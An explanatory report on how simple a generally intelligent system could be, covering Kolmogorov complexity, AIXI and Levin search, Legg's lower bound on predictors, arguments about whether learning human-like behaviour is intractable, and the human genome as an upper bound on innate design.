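# How Simple Can a General Intelligence Be? The Minimum Complexity and the Evidence About It

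## The question and the ways to measure complexity

The minimum complexity of general intelligence is the size of the smallest system that could learn and solve problems across about as wide a range of tasks as people can, including tasks it wasn't prepared for. The human brain shows that such systems can exist, but nobody knows how much smaller or simpler one could be. Proposed answers range from a page of code to the hundred trillion connections of an adult brain, largely because people count different things.

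What is the least complexity a system can have and still be generally intelligent? The answer depends on how we define "general intelligence" and "complexity", and each term has more than one reasonable definition.

The answer matters to AI forecasters because it affects how suddenly AI might advance. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) argues that if efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, human-level AI will probably come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and may improve quickly after that. If intelligence instead consists of many special-case solutions, progress should be gradual. The answer also affects how many groups could build such a system. Anyone can copy a short program, but if it needs a data centre to learn anything useful, only data centre owners can do much with it.

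### What counts as general intelligence

Shane Legg, an AI researcher, once collected 71 definitions of intelligence, as *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* recounts. With Marcus Hutter, Legg condensed the common core into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) calls the "optimization power" concept. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned the phrase into a formula. An agent π sends actions to an environment μ and receives observations and rewards, and the rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. The agent's score is

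$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum runs over every computable environment that keeps to the limit on rewards. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so simple environments dominate. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low. A crude agent that only keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher, because it gets something out of almost any environment.

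This definition affects the minimum in several ways. The score has no pass mark, so somebody has to choose one. It also ignores computing time and memory. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an unfeasibly large table of stored answers. Very short programs can therefore score well even if they need longer than the age of the universe to pick their first move. People might not pass a demanding mark. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they leave open whether people would outscore some learning algorithms. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports including a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify weighting them by simplicity. Different weights would rank agents differently, which could change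 which agent is the smallest above the mark.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. "Cross-domain" rules out Deep Blue and the beaver, which builds dams but could not learn to build a hive by watching bees. "Efficient" means that the resources a system uses count against it. Legg and Hutter had already rejected that condition. They wrote that if a rat had human-level abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person merely because its brain was smaller. For a given standard of performance, a limit on resources can only exclude programs, such as the giant table and the program that would outlast the universe. The shortest qualifying program therefore stays the same length or gets longer.

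A more familiar standard is the range of tasks humans can do. LibreTexts' *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to a textbook on neural networks, counts a computer as intelligent only if it matches or exceeds human thinking ability. Humans meet this standard by definition, so at least one working example exists. The standard is harder to apply to machines that meet only part of it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that AI tends to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, so intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale. A strict reading that allows no gaps raises the minimum complexity, while a looser one that asks for about the same breadth as humans and lets strengths offset weaknesses lowers it. This report uses the looser reading and counts the ability to learn a task, as when a newborn cannot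 do algebra but has what it needs to learn it later.

### What counts as complexity

An adult brain holds decades of learning that a newborn's brain lacks, and a trained machine likewise holds learning that it lacked at the start. A learning program is the code or innate design that a system has before it learns anything. A trained system is the learning program together with everything it has learned. Each has a description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it, and the two lengths can differ enormously.

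Andrej Karpathy's *nanoGPT* shows how much smaller a model's code can be than its parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. It trains versions of GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in 2019, with about 300 lines of code for the model and about 300 more for the training loop. At forty characters a line, the code takes up about 24 kilobytes. According to Mintlify, a site that hosts documentation for nanoGPT, the same code can load a GPT-2 with 1,558 million parameters. At four bytes each, those parameters take up 6.2 gigabytes, roughly 260,000 times the size of the code. The code also doesn't limit the model's size. The number of layers and their width are settings, so changing a few digits can turn a half-gigabyte model into one of six gigabytes, or of sixty given enough hardware to train it.

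Computation and data can also diverge from code length. Willison (2024) reported on llm.c, another of Karpathy's programs, which has about 4,000 lines. It trains the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes on eight A100 graphics chips, for $20, while *nanoGPT* takes about four days on eight A100s. The program with nearly seven times as many lines used about a sixty-fourth of the chip time. The two runs used different text, and the longer code is probably not the whole reason for the gap, but much of any fast program is code that exists only to save time.

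The smallest GPT-2, though far from generally intelligent, shows how many different numbers could be called "the complexity" of one system. The computation figures below use a common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in training and two in use.

| Measure | Value for the smallest GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Description length of the learning program | at most about 600 lines (*nanoGPT*) |
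| Description length of the trained system | at most about 0.5 gigabytes, plus the code |
| Number of parameters | 124 million |
| Computation to train | about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations (llm.c) |
| Computation to run | about 250 million operations per token |
| Amount of data | 10 billion tokens (llm.c) |
| Number of distinct mechanisms | one training procedure; unclear for the trained network |

The last row concerns compactness, which is whether intelligence rests on one general mechanism or many specialised ones. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, which adopts Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, defines "compact" as "non-composite" and sets out two hypotheses. The first is that a single kind of algorithm can solve real-world problems efficiently in all fields, and that getting better at prediction in one field makes a system better in others. The second, the ensemble hypothesis, is that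 efficient general intelligence always works by selecting, generating and combining narrow problem-solvers. The essay predicts a much slower AI takeoff if the ensemble hypothesis is true, because improvements would have to come field by field.

The essay distinguishes compactness from shortness. A program made of a hundred separate ten-line routines is shorter than one indivisible routine of five thousand lines, but it has more parts. A short, compact learning program can also grow many specialised parts as it learns, so the trained system may not be compact. Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, held that the power of intelligence comes from diversity rather than any single principle, and cited the hundreds of differently built regions of the brain. LibreTexts answers that those differences might themselves arise from common principles, just as one law of gravity accounts for comets, planets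 and stars. Anatomy alone cannot settle the disagreement, because it describes the brain's finished parts but gives little information about the rules that built them.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the reference machine

Description length also goes by the name of Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. For a string of bits x, the definition is

$$K_U(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}$$

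Here p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine, the computer that reads the program. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long random string almost never has a description much shorter than itself. No procedure can compute K in general, but people can find a program that prints the string and count its bits, which gives an upper bound on K.

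A file of parameters is one such program. Its length is the number of parameters times the bits that store each one, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes. This figure depends on the counting convention. Choi (2026) observes in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that counting 16 bits per parameter instead of 32 halves it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a network's true complexity can also be much smaller than its parameter count suggests.

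How much smaller depends on where the content came from. Training is a computation, so the learning program, the data and the random seed together describe the finished parameters. For the smallest GPT-2, this description is longer than the parameters themselves, since 10 billion training tokens at 16 bits each take up 20 gigabytes, forty times as much as the parameters. But AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned from games against itself, with no human data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, while the resulting networks are large. By Kolmogorov's measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because a short program can reproduce the whole network with a great deal of computation. Finzi and colleagues find that conclusion absurd and propose another measure,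 which counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. Their complaint is fair, but Kolmogorov's measure is still correct as a measure of the program's length, regardless of how long the program takes to run.

The subscript U in the definition matters more than it looks. Suppose someone switches to another machine, U′. A program q exists that makes U′ imitate U, so every old program still works on the new machine with q in front of it. The complexity of any string therefore rises by at most the length of q, and the same argument runs in the other direction:

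$$|K_U(x)-K_{U'}(x)|\le C$$

The constant C depends on the two machines and not on x. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) concludes from this invariance theorem that the value does not essentially depend on the choice of machine. This is reasonable for long descriptions. If C were a million bits, it would be only 0.002% of the 50 billion bits of the largest GPT-2, but it would be five times the roughly 200,000 bits of *nanoGPT*'s code.

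A program's line count leaves out the software it needs to run. *nanoGPT* is only 600 lines long partly because it calls PyTorch, a large library that does the actual arithmetic, so a count of 600 lines treats PyTorch as part of the reference machine. Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, wrote a program that trains and runs a small GPT in 200 lines of pure Python with no libraries, adding that "everything else is just efficiency." That program still needs a Python interpreter. Similarly, the length of a genome leaves out the cell it needs to function.

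An extreme choice of machine can make the question trivial. Someone could build a computer with a complete intelligent program wired in, which starts whenever the input is a single 1. On that machine general intelligence has a description length of one bit, which is consistent with the invariance theorem. Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that without some particular interpreter all behaviours are equally complex. Bennett also cites Jan Leike's result that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, is optimal only when it is scored using the same machine that it uses itself. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggest allowing only simple machines, but concede that nobody has found an elegant way to pick one. Their suggestion seems good enough in practice. It would mean using an ordinary computer that nobody designed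 with intelligence in mind, counting any library that contributes substantially to the program, and distrusting differences smaller than the length of an interpreter.

### Upper and lower bounds

With a definition of general intelligence and a reference machine in place, the minimum description length is

$$M=\min\{|p| : U(p)\ \text{is generally intelligent}\}$$

A working generally intelligent system with a description of c bits would prove that the minimum, M, is at most c. Later examples can only lower this upper bound. The bound applies only to the measure used, so showing that a learning program is short doesn't show how much computation it needs. Strong performance on one kind of task gives no upper bound on the complexity of general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go and set off an argument in 2017 about how simple intelligence might be, gives an upper bound only on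 the complexity of playing Go.

An upper bound gives almost no information about how far below it the minimum lies. Choi illustrates this with multiplication. A table of every product up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries, and Choi puts it at about 70,000 bits. (That allows 7 bits per entry, but products near 10,000 need 14, so the true table is larger.) The method children learn at school needs only the 10 × 10 table, at 700 bits, and about 100 bits of rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits. Those 800 bits are enough to reproduce the whole large table and to multiply numbers of any length. Someone who had seen only the large table could correctly conclude that multiplication takes at most 70,000 bits, but that bound is nearly ninety times the size of the school method.

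The figure of 800 can be reduced further. Choi describes a man who can only add single digits and carry, and who multiplies 34 by 27 on a scratchpad by repeated addition. He does not need the multiplication table, so the description is shorter, but he takes many more steps. The same tradeoff applies to M. If the definition limits running time, relaxing that limit can only lower the minimum, so two people who assume different limits can give different minimums and both be right.

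A lower bound, a figure that the minimum cannot fall below, is much harder to get because it requires an argument that covers every smaller system. Testing them one by one is infeasible. According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, up to 2^k different predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. For 800 bits, that limit is a 241-digit number. Some of those programs would also run for a very long time before doing anything worth judging, and no general method can identify them in advance.

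To establish a lower bound on the complexity of general intelligence, one has to show that some part of the task forces every program that performs it to be long. Shane Legg did this for programs that must learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity. Counting proves that most long strings have no short description, because there are too few short programs. This helps very little here, because general intelligence is a class of programs rather than one particular string, and a single short program in that class would bring the minimum down. Failed attempts to build small models don't establish a lower bound either, since they only show the limits of those models and the ways people trained them. Someone who had only tried trimming a multiplication table would likewise have thought its 70,000 bits were necessary, even though a short program can compute the same products.

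## What mathematics proves about short and powerful programs

Mathematicians have written down general learners that fit on a page but need far more computing time than any physical machine could supply. In the other direction, Shane Legg has proved that predictors of a certain extreme generality must be long.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out a way to predict any sequence of bits that a computer could generate. His method considers every program for a universal computer and gives each one a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, much as Legg and Hutter's score weights environments. It discards the programs whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that output a 1 next.

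The method makes few mistakes. Its error on each bit is one minus the probability it gave to the bit that came next. Hutter (2003) shows in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the squares of these errors, added up over the whole infinite sequence, come to at most about 0.35 times K, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. If K is 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. Each time the method gives the correct bit a probability below one half, it adds more than 0.25 to the total, so this can happen at most 1,386 times.

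Hutter's AIXI extends the method from prediction to action. The programs now describe possible environments. AIXI keeps those that fit its history of actions and perceptions, weights them by length as before, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step m:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

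Here a is an action, x is a perception (which includes a reward r), and q is a program of ℓ(q) bits that describes an environment. That one line is nearly the whole definition. The only assumption is that the environment follows some computable probability distribution.

No computer can carry out either recipe. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general procedure can identify them all, so a computer can never finish counting the vote. It can approximate the result by running the programs for longer and longer, but Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) point out in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that it can never determine how good its current approximation is. Since AIXI is not a program, its short definition gives no upper bound on the minimum description length, M. Getting a bound from AIXI would require a version that runs.

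### Levin search and AIXItl

Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised, is the simplest method of this kind that a computer can run. It handles problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. According to Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the search runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of ℓ bits a 2^−ℓ share of the computing time, and checks each answer until it finds a correct one. If the best program for the job has ℓ bits, the search takes about 2^ℓ times as long as that program would alone. The pseudocode in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) is only a few lines long. Hutter also found an algorithm that cuts the slowdown to a factor of five, but it must also search through possible proofs, which adds a fixed delay. According to *The New AI*,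 that delay may be large enough to make the algorithm as impractical as Levin search.

AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. Its user picks a maximum program length l, a maximum running time t per action, and a maximum proof length. AIXItl then does the following:

1. It generates every string of bits of the chosen proof length and keeps the ones that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own future reward.
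2. It collects the programs that these proofs are about and drops any longer than l bits.
3. Before each action, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Hutter proves that, measured by those estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent that stays within the length and time limits and whose estimates have a short enough proof. AIXItl consists of a fixed piece of code plus the digits of the three limits, so doubling l adds about one bit to its length. But each action takes about 2^l × t steps, and checking the proofs beforehand takes time that grows like 2 to the power of the proof length.

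If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had performed a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang, together they would have taken about 4 × 10^115 steps, or roughly 2^384. That is enough to run every 384-bit program for one step. At eight bits per character, 384 bits is 48 characters, or slightly more than one line of code. The 600 lines of *nanoGPT* have about 192,000 bits, and the number of programs of that length, 2^192,000, has nearly 58,000 digits. Even if the code were compressed to a quarter of its length, the number would have more than 14,000 digits. The set-up would take even more steps, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

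None of this matters for description length, however, if running time is unlimited. Salamon and colleagues write that general-purpose learning algorithms fit easily in 100 lines of Python if they have infinite computing power. At forty characters a line, that is 32,000 bits, a sixth of the length of *nanoGPT*. Hutter argues that if any program can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl can too, though enormously more slowly.

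Hutter lists some gaps in that argument. A program might make excellent decisions even if no one can prove that its reward estimates are sound. AIXItl may also switch programs between actions, and a program that carries out its own plans well may be bad at finishing another's, as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game halfway through. These gaps weaken the guarantee for AIXItl but give little reason to doubt the broader conclusion that, with unlimited computation, M is tiny.

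### Length at a given computing budget

The useful question is how long a program must be if it must also finish in a reasonable time. Let k(x, y) be the length of the shortest program that reaches intelligence x using at most y steps per action. Here x can be Legg and Hutter's score or any other standard that ranks agents. If the standard is general intelligence, k is M from the previous section with a limit on running time.

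As with M, a looser time limit can only lower k or leave it unchanged. If y is very small, there may be no program that reaches x. If y is unlimited, k falls to about a page of code for any level x that a computable agent can reach, except for the extraordinarily demanding values of x that Legg's theorem concerns. AIXItl also shows roughly how large a y is enough for k to fall to a page. If a program of l bits reaches x in y steps, and its reward estimates have a suitable proof, then a page-long program reaches x in about 2^l × y steps per action after set-up. For l = 1,000, that multiplies the steps by about 10^301.

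Nobody knows the shape of the curve between those extremes. Hutter thinks intelligence is simple in theory, since AIXI "seems to serve all needs". But he agrees with AI researchers who expect a practical system to need special-purpose methods from the start, probably many of them, to keep the computation manageable. That would make k(x, y) much larger at realistic values of y. Salamon and colleagues leave open whether simple, efficient general algorithms exist. The theorems about AIXI and Levin search cannot settle this, because their proofs let y grow without limit.

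Hutter raises another difficulty in measuring k. A teacher could include special-purpose algorithms in AIXI's first perceptions. Hutter concedes that it would then be cheating to say that AIXI contains none, since the boundary between building a system and training it is blurred. A figure for k therefore means little without a statement of what the program receives after it starts.

### Legg's lower bound

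In 2006 Legg asked whether any computable predictor could be both simple and very general, and answered with a proof in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* A predictor here is a program that reads any finite string of bits and always outputs a guess at the next bit. It *can learn to predict* a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is correct. This standard is easy to meet, because the predictor may use any amount of time, memory and data, and nobody has to know when it has made its last mistake.

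A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences (Legg, Lemma 3.2). For example, a sequence might start with a billion random bits and continue with zeros forever. The shortest program that prints it is about a billion bits long, yet a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it. Other short predictors can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed string, however long and random that string is.

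Lemma 3.3 shows that for every predictor, there is a sequence on which it gets every bit wrong. We can build this sequence by running the predictor on the bits so far, starting with none, and adding the opposite of its guess each time. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The first bit is then 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, which makes the second bit 0, and so on. The result is 101010…, an extremely simple sequence on which this predictor is always wrong.

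The sequence is never much more complex than the predictor it defeats. A program that prints it needs only a copy of the predictor and a little code to flip each guess, so the program is longer than the predictor by at most a constant c. If the predictor randomizes its guesses, the sequence takes whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor is right at most half the time on average.

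No predictor can learn every computable sequence, but Lemma 4.2 shows how one can learn all the simple ones, meaning those that some program of n bits or fewer can print. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of n bits or fewer that keep printing bits forever. To guess the next bit, it runs all the programs up to that length in parallel until h of them have printed more bits than the sequence has so far. It then picks one whose output matches the sequence and copies its next bit. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), storing it takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus some fixed code.

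Theorem 4.3 shows that nothing much shorter will do. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. By Lemma 3.3, some sequence defeats it, and that sequence must have a complexity above n, or the predictor would have learned it. The same sequence has a complexity of at most the predictor's length plus c. The predictor's own complexity K(p) must therefore satisfy

$$K(p) > n - c$$

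Together with Lemma 4.2, this shows that the shortest such predictor is n bits long, to within a logarithmic term plus a constant.

Legg also found a limit on what anyone can prove about such predictors. Suppose a formal system contained a proof, for some large n, that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and print the predictor. The search program would need only some fixed code and about log n bits to specify n, so for large n it would be a far shorter description of the predictor than Theorem 4.3 allows. Such proofs therefore cannot exist beyond some value of n, which Legg puts at around 1,000 for reasonable formal systems and reference machines. The argument is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements have no proof. Legg concludes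 that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. People could still build a powerful predictor and test it, even though they could never prove that it learns every sequence up to such a high complexity.

### Whether more capable AI must be more complicated

Legg's theorem is mathematically sound, but "powerful" in it means able to learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, including those constructed only to make the predictor fail. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof of a broader claim, that AI must become more complicated as it becomes more capable. Legg came close to this claim, writing that the results extend to agents that learn from rewards and that very powerful ones "are necessarily complex". Legg and colleagues likewise concluded in 2008 that there is no hope for an implementable algorithm that could learn any computable data.

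Legg's Lemma 6.2 shows how unusual the difficult sequences are. It describes a predictor of fixed length that, after reading n bits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit of the first program whose output matches. This predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps, apart from a finite number of early bits. A sequence it cannot learn must keep including bits that take longer. Any such bit beyond the 400th would take more steps than the imaginary computer made of atoms could have performed since the Big Bang. If computers can simulate the processes around us within the 2^n limit, a single short program can learn all of them in Legg's sense, and the lower bound for the sequences they produce falls to a constant.

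The predictor in Lemma 6.2 is far too slow to be practical, but Legg notes that the proof still works for measures of complexity that include running time, so the theorem has some relevance to k(x, y). Suppose a predictor has to learn every sequence that a program of n bits can generate at y steps per bit. It cannot learn the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its guess, and that sequence takes hardly longer to generate than the guesses. The predictor must therefore be about n bits long or take at least about y steps per guess. A short predictor is possible, but it has to be at least about as slow as the programs it predicts. The theorem does not show that a predictor must be slow or long to handle the narrower range of problems that people face.

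Humans are generally intelligent, but they don't meet Legg's standard for even modest values of n. A cipher program of a few thousand bits can print a stream that nobody could learn to predict in a lifetime. The theorem would give a lower bound on the complexity of general intelligence if general intelligence required learning every sequence of complexity up to some particular n, but nobody has shown that it does. The theorem also implies nothing when n is smaller than the constant c, which depends on the reference machine and for which Legg gives no value.

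Legg's theorem also concerns the learning program, not what it learns. A short predictor that has learned a sequence repeating the same billion random bits needs those bits to make its next guess, but it gets them from the sequence, so its code gets no longer. Similarly, changing a few digits in *nanoGPT* is enough to train a much larger model. More capable systems may well be more complicated once trained, because they have absorbed more facts and skills, and that could make them harder to interpret, but the evidence for this would have to come from studying trained systems. The theorem gives no reason to expect the learning programs to get longer too, unless "more capable" means able to learn every sequence up to an ever higher complexity.

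Legg considered narrowing the problem to sequences that are quick to compute. This restriction alone makes the problem trivial, because the predictor in Lemma 6.2 learns all of them. Legg suggested also limiting the predictors' resources, and perhaps asking how fast they learn, but said this would make the analysis much more difficult. Salamon and colleagues discuss two older results that suggest what such an analysis would have to include. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that with limited data, one learning algorithm can beat another only if its guesses suit its environment. How short a good learner can be therefore depends on how regular the world is. Manuel Blum's speedup theorem suggests that there may be no faster way to predict some physical processes than to let them run. That would limit how quickly a program of any length could predict them.

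### The argument that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Another impossibility argument concerns the computation needed to find an intelligent program. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that producing human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required become impractically large as situations become more complex. Even if they are right, M could still be small, since a short program can be very hard to find.

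Van Rooij and colleagues begin by granting that human thought is a form of computation, so some program does behave like a person. (Landgrebe and Smith (2026) deny this in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that no model people can produce could capture the behaviour of systems as complex as human beings, which would leave no upper bound to look for.) Van Rooij and colleagues then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can draw as many pairs as she likes from a distribution D. Each pair consists of a situation s and something a human might do in it. She may use any learning method, present or future.

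Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most K bits that behaves as a human might slightly more often than random guessing would:

$$P(\text{human-like})\;\ge\;\frac{\text{number of human-like behaviours}}{\text{number of possible behaviours}}+\varepsilon$$

A behaviour is human-like if a human might show it in the given situation, so the fraction is the chance that a random guess looks human. The margin ε may be small, but it must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n, the length in bits of the situation's description. For a 1,000-bit description, a margin of 1/n would be a tenth of a percentage point. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

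The next premise is a theorem about a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. We are given samples of inputs, each paired with a single correct bit, and promised that either an efficient program of at most k bits gets every answer right or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many problems that computer scientists believe have none.

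Van Rooij and colleagues connect the two problems with a proof by contradiction. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the bits as behaviours. They then test the resulting program on fresh samples, and repeat the whole process enough times to rule out bad luck. If the best program clearly does better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, the other case holds. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. They conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists and that any AI people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They extend this to individual abilities such as language and perception. They also reject building a mind one part at a time, because a fast way to make and combine the parts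 would be a fast way to make the whole.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes meaning during the argument. In van Rooij and colleagues' description of the task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof needs this broader definition because the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble human behaviour. A method could therefore work well on human behaviour and fail on those samples without contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method learns every distribution of this kind, but computer scientists already knew that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn.

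The same reasoning would rule out things that machines already do. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. Learning to classify ImageNet would then be intractable, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012. The reasoning would even imply that no machine can feasibly learn to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a mid-grey. Language models also count against the argument. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 word pieces and correctly predicts the next one in human writing far more often than the one time in 50,000 expected by chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is a small part of human behaviour and that their theorem is about what happens as situations grow. But they say existing systems fail to reach even a very small margin over chance,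 and on text these systems easily exceed it.

 

The proof fails because it covers the worst case, while the claim is about one particular case. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that a problem can be intractable in general while many instances are easy, because they contain regularities that a solver can exploit. Human behaviour has many such regularities. Guerzhoy's examples are that natural images have a layered structure and that people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A learning method can also have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, that suits the data. Convolutional networks succeeded on ImageNet partly because their design suits natural images.

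Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty, because Dr. Ingenia has better data and an easier target than any actual engineer. Guerzhoy replies that her task is also harder in one way, because her method must work on arbitrary distributions. The result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of learning from human data.

One repair would be to argue that human behaviour includes some unlearnable parts, because people can carry out almost any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do so in their heads, given how little working memory they have. They can do more with pen and paper, but then the data might include their intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. Leaving those steps out can make the problem impossible for uninteresting reasons. For instance, no machine could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret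 random key, but neither could another person. A successful repair would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that it is easy to learn.

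## The human genome as an upper bound

With unlimited computing time, a page of code is enough for general intelligence, but no machine could run that code long enough to get an answer. A human brain works in real time, and it grows from a fertilised egg, so its innate design must fit in the information the egg carries, most of which is in its DNA. The length of the human genome is therefore an upper bound on the description length of a learning program that runs at a practical speed, if the reference machine is a living cell.

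### From the whole genome to the useful part

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each takes 2 bits to record because there are four possible bases, so the whole sequence takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. People carry two copies, but they are nearly identical. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?*, an essay on how much information a brain needs, puts the difference between one person's genome and a standard reference sequence at about 4 megabytes. The 775 megabytes are about one and a half times the size of the smallest GPT-2's parameters and 32,000 times the size of *nanoGPT*'s code.

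Much of this DNA probably does nothing for the body. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) lists a pufferfish with as many genes as a human but only an eighth of the DNA, and a fern with 77 times as much DNA as a human.

Biologists can estimate the useful share by comparing species. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so DNA with a function changes more slowly over millions of years than DNA without one. According to *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?*, which relies on a 2013 paper by Dan Graur and colleagues, less than 2% of human DNA codes for proteins and another 3 to 13% has changed unusually slowly. The essay concludes that at most 10 to 15% could matter, or 75 to 115 megabytes. These comparisons can miss DNA that gained its function recently. Counting all the DNA that takes part in some chemical process would give a much larger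 share, but *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) points out that such activity does not show that selection has shaped the sequence.

Even the useful DNA may hold less than two bits of information per base. Hledík and colleagues measure information by how far selection narrows the range of sequences that could have evolved. If selection allows only one base at each of n positions, those positions hold 2n bits. But at many positions, selection only makes one base somewhat more likely than another. In one of their simulations, 1,000 positions with two variants each could have held 1,000 bits but held only 88. This measure suits the question of minimum complexity because any working genome would be enough.

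A shortened description would also have to record where the useful stretches lie. If there were a million of them, using 50 bits to record the position and length of each would add about 6 megabytes. The rest of the sequence could be any simple filler.

Some of the useful DNA builds livers and skin rather than brains, but how much is hard to say because neurons need many of the same genes as other cells. In 2010, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil put the brain's share at about half, according to a press report that readers quoted on Slashdot (2010). That would leave roughly 40 to 60 megabytes, but his figure is a guess. Even without it, the bound of about 100 megabytes holds if the estimate of how much DNA is useful is right.

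### Smith's estimate from the protein network

Smith gets a far smaller figure by counting information at a later stage than DNA. He treats human development as a pipeline from DNA through RNA to proteins, then to cell types, the brain, and finally speech and books. He estimates the bits at each stage, including 5.8 billion in the DNA and at least 200 trillion in the synapses of a brain. The later stages are large partly because information enters from outside. The narrowest stage gives the best upper bound because it limits how much design can pass from the egg to the brain.

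For Smith, this is the network of reactions among a cell's proteins and other chemicals. He models it as a set of equations for how quickly the concentration of each chemical changes. Someone who knew these equations and the concentrations in a fertilised egg could, in principle, compute how the body and brain develop. Smith estimates the length of this description as follows:

1. He counts the chemicals. His "bacterial model" has 23,000 proteins, one per gene, and 10,000 other chemicals, for a total of 33,000. His "exon-dominance model" also counts the pieces that cells cut RNA into, at 16.6 per gene, which raises the total to 414,800.
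2. He assumes that two other chemicals directly affect each one, and counts the bits needed to identify them.
3. He adds 48 bits per chemical for the strengths of the interactions (eight coefficients at 6 bits each).
4. He adds 5 bits per chemical for its concentration in the egg.

Smith's totals are 2.4 megabits for the bacterial model and 32.4 megabits for the other. His figures for the second step, 0.66 and 10.4 megabits, match his formula only with natural logarithms, but counting bits requires base-2 logarithms. The corrected totals are about 2.7 and 37 megabits. The correction is small compared with the other uncertainties, since Smith allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction.

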